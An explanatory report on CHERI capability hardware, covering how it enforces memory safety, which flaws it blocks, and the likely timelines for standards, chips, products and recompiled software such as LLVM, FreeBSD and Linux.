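# How long capability hardware would take to protect systems in the field

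## What does capability hardware protect, and what must change before it does?

Capability hardware is a processor that checks each use of memory against a record of what the program may access. The main design is CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), which the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International began developing in 2010. Designers can add CHERI to an existing processor family, such as Arm's or the open RISC-V design.

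Capability hardware is designed to address an old weakness in C and C++, the languages used to write the major operating systems and much of the software in routers and industrial controllers. C programs access memory through pointers, which on a conventional processor are just numeric addresses. Nothing ties a pointer to the object it belongs to, so a program with a bug can read or overwrite something else. Memory safety prevents this by limiting a program to memory it is allowed to use, within the bounds of each object (spatial safety) and only while that object still exists (temporal safety).

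CHERI protects a machine only if the machine has a new chip and runs software rebuilt for that chip. Most servers, phones, controllers and embedded devices will therefore remain unprotected for years after the first usable chips appear. That delay matters more if flaws become easier to find. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, expects AI to multiply the number of vulnerabilities found and attackers to automate the whole process of exploiting them, according to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026).

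### One byte past the end of a buffer

The University of Cambridge's *Answers*, worked solutions to a CHERI exercise, contain a minimal example of writing past the end of an array. A C program sets aside two neighbouring arrays, `lower`, which is 16 bytes long, and `upper`. The program stores the letter "a" in the first byte of `upper`, then calls a function that writes "b" at position 16 of `lower`. C counts from zero, so the last valid position in `lower` is 15, and position 16 is the first byte of `upper`.

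On an ordinary RISC-V processor, the write succeeds. The program prints "b" where it had stored "a", and no error appears. An attacker who controls what the program writes, and how far past the end, can use the same mistake to overwrite more important data, such as the address where the processor continues when the function ends.

With a CHERI compiler and a CHERI processor, the same source code runs like this:

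1. The compiler adds an instruction that creates a capability for `lower`. This is a pointer that carries the address, the start and end of the 16 bytes, and permission to read and write them.
2. The function receives the capability and adds 16 to its address. The address now lies just past the end of the array, but the bounds have not moved.
3. The function tries to store "b" through the capability. The store instruction compares the address with the bounds, and the processor raises a fault instead of writing.
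4. The program stops, and `upper` still holds "a".

The function is four instructions long in both builds, and neither build contains an explicit check. The check is part of the store instruction, so a programmer cannot forget to write it.

Each capability also has a tag, a single bit that ordinary instructions cannot set, so an attacker cannot use a capability after overwriting its bounds. *CHERI* (Watson, Chisnall and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules. The processor creates the first capabilities when it starts up, every later one derives from an earlier one, and no instruction can widen the bounds. If a program writes ordinary data over a stored capability, the hardware clears the tag and the capability stops working. The University of Cambridge's *SOSP 2023 CHERI Exercises* (2023) include a program that corrupts one of its own pointers and then reads through it. The ordinary build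 reads from the altered address, but the CHERI build stops with a tag fault, even though that address is still inside the original bounds.

The hardware compresses bounds to save space, so they are not always exact for large objects. In *Answers*, from CTSRD-CHERI's exercises, a buffer of 1,048,577 bytes gets bounds 2,047 bytes too wide. A one-byte overrun of that buffer raises no fault, but it lands in padding and does not damage neighbouring objects.

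Temporal safety is the harder problem, because nothing in a capability records whether its object still exists. CHERI systems quarantine freed memory and reuse it only after sweeping through memory to cancel any capabilities that still point to the freed area. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that this does not work for the stack, the scratch area that functions use while they run, because programs reuse stack memory too often.

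### How many flaws this covers

The most commonly quoted figure, that 70% of serious flaws are memory-safety flaws, is becoming outdated. CPO Magazine, reporting on a guide that the US agencies NSA and CISA published in June 2025, put Microsoft's share at about 70% in 2016 and 50% in more recent studies. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share on Android fell below 20% in 2025, after Google moved much of its new code to Rust, a language that prevents most such errors.

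The flaws that attackers actually use are a different set again. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026) ranks the types of error behind them, and memory-safety types make up 32 of the 104 entries in the top ten. The largest single type, with 20 entries, is command injection, where a program passes an attacker's text to the operating system as a command, and CHERI does not prevent it.

Capability hardware also doesn't stop every memory-safety flaw. Watson and colleagues cite an analysis in which Microsoft's security team found that CHERI would reliably stop a little over two thirds of them. Memory-safety flaws make up about half of all flaws, so a company with Microsoft's mix of software might expect CHERI to stop about a third of its flaws. This estimate is rough because the two fractions come from different years and different sets of flaws.

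The share is higher in operating-system kernels, which are mostly written in C. In *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel*, Li, Zhang and colleagues classified 439 flaws in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels by hand and judged that CHERI would block 267, or 61%. That count depends on the kernel cancelling pointers to freed memory, which the kernel of CheriBSD, the CHERI version of FreeBSD, did not do when they examined it. Without this step, the count drops to 154, or 35%. They are unsure whether a kernel can do it at an acceptable speed, so the lower figure seems safer to plan with for now.

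Even in the better case, 172 kernel flaws remain, including 36 access-control failures, 31 uses of uninitialised memory and 24 kernel hangs. Many are logic errors, where the code does the wrong thing with memory it is allowed to use. CHERI also cannot stop attacks that exploit stolen passwords or misconfiguration, because an intruder who logs in with a valid password, or who finds a controller on the internet with no password, makes no illegal memory access for the processor to catch.

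CHERI also turns what would have been a takeover into a crash, and a crash matters more in a substation than on a laptop. Watson and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a reliable crash is enough to call a flaw mitigated. For a web server that restarts in seconds, a crash is plainly better than a takeover. But an attacker who can crash a protective relay at will can still stop it from cutting power to a faulty line.

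### Why an update cannot deliver it

Vendors fix most flaws with software updates, but they cannot deliver CHERI this way. The *CHERI technology overview* (2025) from the CHERI Alliance, the industry body that promotes the design, includes a slide headed "CHERI requires new hardware".

The processor's registers, which hold the values its instructions work on, have to be wider. In Morello, Arm's experimental CHERI processor, a capability register is 129 bits wide: 64 for the address, 64 for the bounds and permissions, and one for the tag. The caches and the path to main memory must carry the tags along with the data, and main memory must store them, either in spare error-correction bits or in a separate table. The processor also needs new instructions for handling capabilities. In Morello, these changes added less than 6% to the area of the part of the chip that holds the processor cores and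 caches. The changes are modest, but they can't be made to a chip after it has been manufactured.

Capability hardware also changes the pointer format. *Adversarial CHERI Exercises and Missions*, by Watson, Davis and colleagues, includes a short program that prints the size of a pointer, which is 8 bytes in the ordinary build and 16 in the CHERI build. This difference changes the layout of any data structure that contains a pointer, so developers have to recompile the program together with the libraries it shares pointers with.

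The Morello Project's *CHERIseed* imitates the checks in software on an ordinary machine. But it reproduces only part of CHERI, and it is meant to help developers find code that would fail on the real hardware.

Capability hardware fully protects only pure-capability code, which is software in which every pointer is a capability. Many CHERI processors can also run legacy binaries, which are programs compiled for ordinary pointers, but without giving each pointer its own bounds, so these programs remain as exposed as before. One machine can run both kinds of code. In 2024, a CheriBSD desktop could have a pure-capability kernel and windowing system while its web browser, probably its most exposed program, was still a legacy binary.

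### The chain of delays

Seven things have to happen before a protected device is at work in a substation or a data centre.

| Step | What happens | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-set standard | Processor companies agree on the exact instructions and capability format | Experience with prototypes |
| Processor design | A designer adds CHERI to a processor core | At least a draft of the standard |
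| Chip | A manufacturer builds the core into a chip and tests it | A finished core |
| Product design | An equipment maker designs a device around the chip | Chip samples, or a firm specification |
| Rebuilt software | Developers recompile, repair and test their code | A compiler and an emulator |
| Certification | A testing body or a customer approves the device | Near-final hardware and software |
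| Replacement in the field | Owners install the new device, often only when the old one is due to go | A product on sale |

The CHERI project began in 2010, and its first processor cores ran in 2011 on reprogrammable chips. Morello, the first CHERI design in purpose-made silicon, arrived in January 2022, according to *Redesigning Hardware to Support Security* (Farrow, 2022). Those twelve years were mostly research that nobody has to repeat, so they are a poor guide to how long the next chip will take.

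Some of the steps overlap, because designers began building chips before the standard was ratified. Arm and Microsoft had both produced CHERI processors by 2024, while in August 2025 the CHERI Alliance still listed the RISC-V standard as "ratified soon". A chip built early may need its own compiler and its own builds of every program if it differs from the final standard.

Software can be developed furthest before commercial chips arrive, because developers can work on emulators and prototype boards. By late 2023, when no commercial CHERI chip had shipped, CheriBSD came with roughly 10,000 pure-capability software packages. Watson and colleagues report that some of these pass extensive tests and are in daily use, while others are "known to compile but little more".

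When two steps run in parallel, the slower one determines the delay. If the chip and product design together take five years and the software takes three, finishing the hardware a year sooner brings the first protected product forward by a year, but finishing the software sooner does not. Certification comes mostly after both, because testers need something close to the final device, although the paperwork can start earlier. Owners can begin replacing their equipment only once the new product is available, so the full replacement period is added to the earlier delays.

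### Mean age and service life

How long replacement takes depends on four quantities that are easy to confuse. The installed base is all the units of a kind of equipment now in use. Service life is the time from a unit's installation to its removal, which can come well after the vendor stops supporting it or accountants write it off. Mean age is the average time since the units now in use were installed. Turnover is the fraction of the installed base that owners replace in a year.

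Suppose an electricity company has 1,000 protective relays and keeps each one for 20 years. If it has always bought them at a steady rate, it replaces 50 a year, or 5%, and its relays are evenly spread in age from new to 20 years, with a mean age of 10. Ten years after protected models went on sale, the company would have replaced 500 of its old relays and would still be using the other 500. Someone who mistook the mean age for the service life would expect all the old relays to be gone by then.

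Growth makes the mistake worse. If the same company doubles its network by installing another 1,000 relays in a single year, the mean age drops to about 5 years. The old relays are replaced no sooner than before, and if the new ones lack capability hardware, the company has added 1,000 unprotected units that will stay in service for 20 years.

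## When can manufacturers buy capability processors?

At the end of 2026, a company that wants to build CHERI into its protective relays has few processors to choose from. It can order a microcontroller from SCI Semiconductor, a British start-up. If it needs something more powerful, it can license a processor design or buy a development kit, but no finished chip of that kind seems to be on sale.

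According to the CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026), adoption was growing but consisted mostly of evaluation, prototypes and early pilots. Software was maturing quickly and hardware more slowly. Most organisations still depended on prototype chips, development boards, early microcontrollers or FPGAs, which are reprogrammable chips that can stand in for a processor. The Alliance is an industry group that promotes CHERI, so it is probably right that the hardware is behind. It also lists weak commercial demand among the main barriers.

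DSIT's *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), a study for the UK's science and technology ministry, describes how weak demand and a lack of hardware reinforce each other. Chipmakers won't build hardware that has no software, developers won't write software for hardware that doesn't exist, and customers don't ask for either because most are unaware of the risk. The British government paid for the Morello prototype partly to break this cycle.

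### Microcontrollers

A microcontroller is a small, cheap chip that runs a single device, such as a sensor, a door lock or a simple relay. SCI's chip, ICENI, uses CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for small 32-bit devices that Microsoft began and an open-source community now develops. CHERIoT processors cover roughly the same range as Arm's M profile, the family of designs inside many of today's microcontrollers, and are too small for a phone or a server.

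CHERIoT's developers last changed its instruction set in December 2024. In November 2025, they announced in CHERIoT Platform's *CHERIoT 1.0 Released!* that the first ICENI chips were on their way back from the factory and that SCI would move to mass production in 2026. The first chips were made less than a year after the instruction set was settled, although work on the processor core had started well before then.

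SCI's progress since then is less clear. In September 2026 it raised £5 million to increase production and had more than £2 million in orders, according to Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026). Two months later, a notice in a British electronics magazine still described the company as "developing" its ICENI microcontrollers and processors (Hackett, *SCI Semiconductor*, 2026). These reports are consistent with SCI supplying its first customers while it prepares to make chips in quantity.

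The orders are small by industry standards. If an ICENI chip cost £2, which is only a guess, £2 million would buy a million, and chipmakers sell tens of billions of microcontrollers a year. Governments may matter more than commercial buyers at this stage. SCI says it has £7.7 million in committed government contracts, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Onsemi picks up Codasip’s low-end RISC-V business for $14.5 million* (2026), though this figure may overlap with the orders. SCI doesn't seem to be short of money, since Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M as Its Memory-Safe Chip Goes From Concept to* (2026) describes the September funding round as heavily oversubscribed.

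A relay maker would still hesitate to design a product around a chip from one young company, because it may need to buy the same part for 15 years. CHERIoT's open design helps because another chipmaker can build a compatible part, and the CHERIoT announcement hints that others are already working on one. Engineers can also start work before they have the final chip. *Upstream target support for CHERI-enabled architectures* notes that CHERIoT development boards are already available from lowRISC, a non-profit chip designer in Cambridge.

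### Mid-range processors

Routers, car computers and larger industrial controllers need a processor that can run Linux or a similar operating system. The main supplier of CHERI designs in this class is Codasip, a European company that licenses processor cores to chipmakers. In April 2026 it announced that it would sell its low-end business and concentrate on CHERI. The American chipmaker Onsemi completed its purchase of that business in October for a reported $14.5 million, taking 27 of Codasip's about 260 employees.

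Codasip's chief executive, Ron Black, described the company's plans in the CHERI Alliance interview *Why Codasip went all‑in on CHERI*. Codasip now offers a CHERI core with an operating system, compiler and debugger, and an FPGA kit that customers can use to start development. It also intends to sell its own chips, because several defence and critical-infrastructure customers asked for a physical product. Black expects defence to buy first and critical infrastructure to follow in the medium term.

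A licensed core needs much more work before it becomes a chip. The customer has to combine it with memory and other circuits, pay a factory to make the chip, and test it. Readers of announcements can easily miss the difference between a core and a chip. In 2024 DSIT wrote that Codasip had announced a first commercial CHERI chip, yet in 2026 Black was describing chips as a new line of business.

Codasip's change of direction is only modest evidence of demand. Black says that customer demand is now bringing the technology to market. But the company's board was already exploring a sale nine months before the interview, and Jon Peddie Research points out that it has become hard to make money from ordinary RISC-V cores because so many cheap and free ones are available. Codasip might have needed a new specialism even if interest in CHERI had stayed flat.

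In March 2026 lowRISC released Mocha, the first open-source CHERI subsystem able to run Linux (lowRISC, *CHERI Mocha memory safe compute subsystem is now open*, 2026). Chipmakers can evaluate and copy from the 64-bit design, which saves them a licence fee and some engineering, but they still have to turn it into a chip.

Morello gives a rough idea of how long it takes to get from a firm decision to a chip. The British government announced the programme behind it in January 2019, three years before the first boards arrived. A commercial chip could take longer, because Codasip is far smaller than Arm and a production chip needs much testing that a prototype can skip. But later designers could save time by looking up answers to many questions that Arm had to settle. Three years seems a reasonable estimate for a mid-range chip, and it fits Black's stated aim of being a successful semiconductor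 company in three years, or about 2029.

### Phones and servers

Morello is still the only CHERI processor of this class to have been manufactured. It is a prototype that phone and server makers can't order as a component. Neither Arm nor any other maker of phone or server processors appears to have announced a commercial successor. Google, Apple and Microsoft contribute to CHERI work, according to the CHERI Alliance, but none seems to have committed to a product.

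DSIT rated phone makers unlikely to adopt CHERI in the near term. Phone chips have little spare space, and CHERI would compete for it with features that customers specifically ask for. Each new design is slow and expensive, and an enormous amount of existing software would need updating. But only a handful of companies make the decisions, which could make adoption easier. If Apple chose CHERI, it could change the chip, the operating system and the phone together.

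Cloud servers that use RISC-V face a further obstacle. A cloud company divides each server among many customers with a hypervisor, a program that runs several virtual machines on one computer. RISC-V International, the body that publishes the RISC-V standard, lists hypervisor support as experimental in its draft CHERI specification because nobody has fully prototyped it. Its August 2026 release notes, *Release with small clarifications following v0.9.9-ar20260707* (2026), leave hypervisor support out of version 1.0. A chipmaker could therefore follow version 1.0 exactly and still lack a standard way to protect a typical cloud server.

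### The RISC-V standard

The standard itself is more than a year late. RISC-V International's *CHERI Ratification Plan*, dated December 2024, scheduled the specification freeze for June 2025 and the board's approval for 28 August. Another version scheduled the steering committee's vote for 1 September.

The freeze matters most to chipmakers because the specification can change afterward only to fix serious bugs. Until then, the bit patterns that represent each instruction can still change, which could make an early chip incompatible with later software.

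Most of the delay has come in architecture review, where a committee of senior designers checks that a proposal fits the rest of RISC-V. The group writing the CHERI specification was due to request this review in February 2025. In mid-March the committee and the group were still reworking the document's structure, and the technical review had not begun (Waterman, 2025, *ARC Minutes 2025-03-18*). The committee received an updated draft in September and met the group in October to rework the draft's organisation and naming, according to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Tech Journal*.

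By December 2025 the CHERI group was one of 13 that had overrun a two-year limit. Its members told the steering committee that the text was stable and that they were waiting for final instruction codes (RISC-V International, *2025-12-10 TSC Overflow Meeting*, 2025). In April 2026 Kurd, a Codasip engineer who works on the specification, still called the architecture review the main hurdle (*Standardisation Status*, slides, 2026). Kurd hoped to finish the review that month, hold the public review in June and July, and have the specification ready for ratification in August.

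The review then led to a large change in version 0.9.8, which moved the CHERI instructions to a different part of the encoding space, according to RISC-V International's *Notable changes in the RISC-V CHERI specification since v0.9.7.1*. Cores and compilers that followed earlier drafts therefore needed updating. Changes since then have been smaller, and the August 2026 release of version 0.9.9 contains mostly clarifications and formatting fixes.

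The steering committee gave the CHERI group another year in a vote that closed on 1 July 2026, with 20 of 26 members in favour and none against. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Vote Status*, a running list of its ballots, shows no vote to freeze the CHERI specification up to late August. Before such a vote, the group must get the review committee's approval, update the simulators and tests for every capability format it wants to freeze, and update at least one processor core to match the specification.

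The steps after a freeze are fairly quick. RISC-V's Server Platform Specification passed its freeze vote in early February 2026, and the steering committee voted to send it to the board two months later. Ratification of the CHERI standard in the first half of 2027 therefore looks achievable, but earlier forecasts have proved too optimistic. In December 2024 the group thought ratification was about eight months away, and in April 2026 Kurd thought it was still about four months away.

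SCI went ahead without the standard. CHERIoT's developers intend version 2.0 to follow it while still accepting the same source code, so an ICENI customer should be able to recompile their code for a later chip without rewriting it. Companies building Linux-class chips have more reason to wait, because they rely on compilers and operating systems that many other people maintain. Kurd expects the developers of that software to be able to merge CHERI support into their main versions only after the standard is frozen.

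### The 2024 forecast

After a chip goes on sale, manufacturers still need time to design it into their products. DSIT gives lead times of two to three years for simple connected devices, five to six for phones, five to eight for cars, and at least five for telecoms equipment and defence.

The reasons differ by industry. Telecoms companies need to earn back what they spent on large amounts of expensive equipment. Carmakers have to coordinate many suppliers and satisfy different regulations in each market, though their design cycles are getting shorter. Embedded processors are simpler and cheaper to design, and many new devices have no old code to carry over.

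The researchers combined published statistics and desk research with interviews and a survey. They identified 394 firms in the potential British market, but estimated that only 875 people, in 136 companies, knew CHERI well. Most of them were in Britain, and government funding had drawn many of them in. The lead times are best read as informed guesses by people who knew their own industries but had never sold a CHERI product. People who have joined a programme may also be optimistic about it.

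DSIT expected embedded devices to adopt CHERI first, and the first commercial chip was indeed a microcontroller. Its forecast of two to three years looks less accurate. Counted from the study's publication in May 2024, that period runs from mid-2026 to mid-2027, and by late 2026 no connected device containing a CHERI chip seems to be on general sale. Device makers could not get an ICENI chip until about the end of 2025. If they need two years from then, the first products will arrive around the start of 2028.

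### Earliest dates for volume sales

The earliest plausible year for buying microcontrollers in volume is 2027, since SCI was still raising money to increase production in September 2026. A range of 2027 to 2029 allows for trouble at SCI and time for a second supplier to appear. Mid-range chips could follow in 2029 if Codasip or one of its customers moves quickly, or as late as 2032 if the standard slips by another two years. Phone and server processors have no separate date because their makers usually design them for particular products, so the product dates below also apply to the chips.

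The table gives estimates of when protected products could go on ordinary commercial sale. The earliest date is the first year in which a maker could reasonably commit to CHERI, plus the shortest lead time. The later date is for makers that wait three more years to commit and then take the longest lead time, which is assumed to be eight years where DSIT gives only a minimum.

| Equipment | Earliest commitment | Lead time | Earliest volume sales | Range |
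|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple connected devices | 2026 | 2–3 years | 2028 | 2028–2032 |
| Defence equipment | 2026 | At least 5 years | 2031 | 2031–2037 |
| Industrial controllers | 2027 | At least 5 years (assumed) | 2032 | 2032–2038 |
| Telecoms equipment | 2027 | At least 5 years | 2032 | 2032–2038 |
| Cars | 2027 | 5–8 years | 2032 | 2032–2038 |
| Phones | 2027 | 5–6 years | 2032 | 2032–2040 |
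| Servers | 2027 | 5–6 years (assumed) | 2032 | 2032–2040 |

Defence starts early because governments are already placing contracts. Telecoms and car companies can commit in 2027, before mid-range chips are on sale, because their engineers can begin work on FPGA kits. DSIT includes industrial control in the embedded sector, but that sector's two to three years seems too short for a protective relay that has to pass certification and a customer's own trials, so the table uses the telecoms figure. A simple controller built around a microcontroller might arrive sooner.

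The phone and server dates are the least certain because they assume that a large chipmaker will commit to CHERI in 2027, and there is no public sign that any will. The later end of each range therefore allows for seven more years of delay, compared with three in the other rows. Even seven may be too few, because phone and server makers could decide never to adopt CHERI. If Arm committed in 2030, the first protected phones would go on sale in 2035 or 2036.

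## What software must be recompiled, and how long does that take?

A manufacturer that buys a capability processor also has to recompile its software as pure-capability code, in which every pointer is a capability. Most programs need very little editing. The delays come mainly from third-party libraries, from compilers and operating systems whose official versions don't yet support CHERI, and from certification.

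### Why old and new code don't mix

CHERI pointers are 16 bytes long, twice the ordinary size, and must start at an address divisible by 16. Suppose a program passes a library a record that contains a 4-byte length followed by a pointer to some text. An ordinary compiler puts the pointer 8 bytes into the record, which is 16 bytes long. A CHERI compiler puts the pointer 16 bytes in, which makes the record 32 bytes long. If the library is an old binary, it will still read the pointer from 8 bytes in, where the new program has only padding.

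Function calls change too. Some C functions, such as `printf`, accept a variable number of arguments. The *CHERI C/C++ Programming Guide* (Watson, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) explains that pure-capability code passes these arguments on the stack and reads them through a bounded capability. Ordinary code normally leaves some of them in registers, so an old caller would put them in a different place from where a new function reads them.

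An old library would fail even if the layouts matched. Ordinary load and store instructions supply only an address, so a CHERI processor checks them against a default capability that defines which memory old code may use. *Bringing memory safety to BSD with CHERI* (Davis, 2026) explains that CheriBSD leaves this default capability empty in a pure-capability program. Old code inside such a program would fault the first time it accessed memory.

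### Rebuilding one program

Imagine a gateway computer in a substation. Its main program collects readings from protective relays and sends them to a control room over an encrypted connection. The program uses OpenSSL for the encryption, the standard C library, and a library from the relay maker that decodes the relays' messages. To protect it fully, the engineers need:

1. A kernel built for CHERI, which saves and restores capabilities when it switches between programs.
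2. A pure-capability C library and run-time linker. The linker joins the program to its libraries at start-up and sets the bounds on global variables.
3. A pure-capability build of OpenSSL and of any library that OpenSSL calls.
4. A pure-capability build of the relay maker's library, or its source code.
5. A fresh build of the gateway program, with the compiler's warnings fixed and the whole system tested again.

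As long as the relay maker supplies only the old binary, the gateway program has to remain a legacy binary and use legacy copies of OpenSSL and the C library. The new kernel can still run the program, but an overrun in any of these parts can corrupt the others, as it could on the old machine.

The engineers could instead move the old library into a small, separate program and exchange messages with it. The messages contain data and no pointers, so the rest of the gateway could be pure-capability code. An attacker who sent a malformed relay message might still take over the small program, but would have to find a way out of it.

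CHERI compilers can also produce hybrid code, in which only the pointers a programmer marks are capabilities. Hybrid code works with old binaries, but Watson and colleagues warn in their programming guide that it provides "little or no memory protection". Protection is also limited when a legacy program passes an address to CheriBSD's kernel, which has to turn the address into a capability. Davis describes the resulting bounds as best effort, because the kernel often has to rely on information from the program.

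### How much code developers have to change

Most modern C and C++ code needs little or no editing, according to Watson and colleagues. Code from the 1980s needs more, because programmers then often kept pointers in ordinary integer variables, which have no room for bounds or a tag. Kernels, memory allocators and language runtimes need the most, because they create and manage pointers for other software.

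The table gives the main measurements. The desktop and FreeBSD figures come from Watson and colleagues. The browser figures come from June 2026 slides that Davis (2026) presented under the same title as the paper. The last row comes from a British defence trial that Faily (2025) analysed in *Biting the CHERI bullet*.

| Software | Size in lines | Lines changed | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop programs and libraries | 6 million | 0.026% | 3 staff months |
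| Chromium browser, main code | 27 million | About 0.045% | 18 staff months, including V8 |
| V8, Chromium's JavaScript engine | 2 million | About 0.8% | Included above |
| FreeBSD kernel | Not given | 1.4% | Not given |
| Library for autonomous systems | 216,650 | 0.018% | Part of a project of up to 12 months |

In the desktop study, the developers changed roughly 1,600 lines out of 6 million. V8 needed about 16,000 changed lines, more than the rest of Chromium's main code, which is more than ten times its size. The 18 staff months spent on Chromium got the browser only "close to functional browsing". That is still a small amount of work for such a large program. Davis points out that Chromium's security team has about 100 members, so 18 staff months is less than a week of the team's work.

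Line counts are a poor guide to how long a port takes. Faily found that developers sometimes needed a long time to work out which lines to change. The people who ported the desktop software and Chromium had helped create CHERI, so they knew where to look. A company's own engineers would probably be slower.

The low percentages also apply to CHERI's default settings, which let a pointer to an array inside a larger record reach the rest of that record, so an overrun can still damage neighbouring fields. A compiler option narrows the bounds to the array, but it breaks some common code, such as linked-list code that calculates a record's address from the address of one of its fields. Developers have to find and annotate these cases, so stronger protection takes more porting work.

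### What happened in the defence trial

The best evidence on how ordinary developers work with CHERI comes from Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory. Dstl gave Morello boards and up to 12 months of funding to 15 teams from companies and universities. Each team chose its own software to port, including a smart camera, a vehicle monitoring system and flight-control components for drones. Only one team had extensive experience with CHERI, though six had used Morello in an earlier government programme.

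Each team wrote a final report, and Faily sorted 321 quotations from the reports into 88 themes. Most teams got their software running with some success, and Faily describes the code changes as comparatively trivial. The library in the table needed 39 changed lines, plus ten more to set up the build tools. Several teams also found that CHERI exposed memory bugs that other tools had missed.

But many teams had to reduce the scope they had agreed. Faily traced the slow progress to missing dependencies, scarce knowledge of CHERI, missing tools, poor performance, an unstable platform and technical debt in the teams' own code. One team couldn't install a Python package because it relied on numpy and scipy, popular numerical libraries that nobody had ported to CheriBSD. Another found that CMake, a widely used build tool, used pointer size to decide whether a machine was 32-bit or 64-bit, which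 failed with CHERI's 128-bit pointers. A third couldn't debug normally inside protected compartments and had to use print statements instead.

Some of these problems should shrink as the tools mature, since the teams were using a prototype board and a research operating system. Better tools will not remove technical debt, however. One team had to separate its application's logic from the code for networking, serial ports and threads before it could move to CheriBSD, and a company with an old, tangled product would face the same job.

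The trial has limits as evidence. Faily alone coded the reports, and commercial restrictions kept the original quotations out of the paper. The teams had applied to take part, so they may have been keener than most. They mainly tested whether their software worked and did little to check that it had become more secure, apart from some ad hoc tests of out-of-bounds access.

One to two years seems a reasonable estimate for a company porting a whole embedded product for the first time. Most teams in the trial spent up to a year on a component or a small application, and a product also needs drivers, third-party libraries and full testing.

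### LLVM

Most CHERI software depends on LLVM, the open-source toolkit behind the Clang compiler for C and C++. CHERI developers have long used their own modified copies, called forks. At the time of *[RFC] Upstream target support for CHERI-enabled architectures*, the developers' proposal to move this work into official LLVM, the main CHERI fork was still based on LLVM 17. CHERIoT's fork was on LLVM 20, with a version based on LLVM 21 ready to follow. A company that uses a fork may therefore have to wait for compiler fixes that are already in official LLVM.

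The proposal covers about 40,000 lines of code, which the developers plan to submit in small pieces. It leaves out the Morello prototype. The work is difficult partly because LLVM has traditionally treated pointers as integers. For example, an optimiser might copy a pointer by loading it as a plain 128-bit number and storing that number elsewhere. On CHERI, this removes the tag and makes the copied pointer useless, so developers have had to find and change such optimisations throughout the compiler.

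In April 2026, *Capabilities Great and Small* (Anderson, 2026) listed definitions for CHERI's registers as already merged into LLVM and its basic instructions as still to come. On 29 May, *[RISC-V][MC] Introduce initial support for RVY (CHERI)* (Richardson and Clarke, 2026) added most of those instructions to LLVM's assembler. Loads, stores and jumps were due to follow, so official LLVM could not yet build a useful CHERI program. Developers were also still writing the standard for how separately compiled CHERI programs and libraries call one another.

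Official LLVM could plausibly compile ordinary CHERI programs by the end of 2027 if the RISC-V standard freezes in the first half of that year. Product makers don't have to wait, because the LLVM forks already work, but they will need a maintained compiler for as long as they support their products. SCI's developers say they are aiming at devices that last ten years or more and would rather maintain support for their first chip in official LLVM than in a separate branch.

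### FreeBSD

FreeBSD is likely to be the first mainstream operating system with CHERI built in. Capabilities Limited, a small British company that helped develop CHERI, has government funding for a 22-month project to move the most reliable parts of CheriBSD into FreeBSD. The company aims to include them in FreeBSD 16.0, due in December 2027 (Davis, *New InnovateUK-funded project to merge CHERI support into FreeBSD*).

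The plan called for kernel patches by March 2026, patches for ordinary programs and libraries by September 2026, support for isolating libraries from one another by February 2027, and temporal safety for programs by June 2027. At the end of January 2026 the CHERI kernel compiled, but nobody had tested it. By June 2026 it booted on Morello and on a draft version of RISC-V CHERI, and most tests of pure-capability programs passed. The developers were still working on a patch that added about 55,000 lines, about 16,000 of them generated by a program.

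A December 2027 release with spatial safety therefore looks achievable. The developers will first have to update their RISC-V work, because it followed version 0.9.3 of the draft standard and version 0.9.8 changed the encoding. Temporal safety is less certain, because it comes last in the plan and Davis groups it with the more disruptive changes that carry a higher adoption risk.

The plan also covers temporal safety only for programs, not the kernel. The lower estimate from the kernel study described earlier, in which CHERI blocked 35% of flaws, is therefore the better guide to FreeBSD 16's kernel.

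### Linux and Zephyr

Linux matters more than FreeBSD for most servers, routers and larger controllers, but its CHERI support is further behind. In April 2025, *CHERI Linux* (Shaw, 2025) described a version that added about 115,000 lines across 4,133 files. By late August, the developers had Linux 6.16 running with a capability for every pointer in the kernel, according to a report on a talk by Shaw, *CHERI with a Linux on top* (Edge, 2025). The kernel did not yet pass all the standard Linux tests.

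The developers are keeping up with official Linux. The Capable Hub lists a January 2026 CHERI version based on Linux 6.18, which had come out less than two months earlier. The CHERI version is still a separate fork, and there seems to be no date for merging it into the official kernel.

The rest of a typical Linux system is less ready. Shaw's team uses a small C library called musl, while most mainstream distributions use the larger glibc and compile much of their software with GCC. The CHERI Alliance's *Prior work on Linux adaptation* describes both the maturity of GCC's CHERI support and the plans for maintaining it as unclear. An equipment maker that assembles its own small Linux system can avoid this problem by using LLVM and musl, but a company that relies on a standard distribution probably can't.

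Official Linux might gain CHERI support between 2029 and 2031, if serious merging starts after the RISC-V standard freezes in 2027 and takes two to four years. FreeBSD's merge is scheduled to take 22 months, even after about fifteen years of work on CheriBSD, and Linux has a larger patch and more maintainers to persuade. Mid-range chips may not arrive until 2029 to 2032, so the Linux merge need not delay makers much if they are willing to start with a fork.

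Zephyr is a small open-source operating system for sensors, controllers and similar devices. Edge reports that developers have ported both Zephyr and FreeRTOS, a similar system, to CHERI hardware. But there appears to be no public date for CHERI support in an official Zephyr release. CHERIoT has its own operating system, which already provides spatial and temporal safety. A device maker using SCI's chip could start with that, but would have to port its application from its current system.

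### What a recompile can't reach

A manufacturer can't recompile a library if it has only the binary. The supplier may refuse to release the source code or may no longer exist. The manufacturer may also have written the software itself but lost the source or the ability to reproduce the old build. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is in industrial equipment.

Running the old binary unprotected isn't always possible either, because a CHERI processor can run legacy code only if it was compiled for the same processor family. The CHERI processors now coming to market are RISC-V designs, while much existing equipment uses Arm chips. A company that moves from Arm to RISC-V would have to replace its old Arm libraries or run them in an emulator.

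Programmers must convert hand-written assembly manually because it specifies exact instructions and registers, which a compiler can't convert. OpenSSL, for example, uses assembly to speed up encryption, and CheriBSD gained CHERI versions of these routines only in its July 2026 release (CheriBSD, 2026). Until a CHERI version is available, developers can often use a slower C version.

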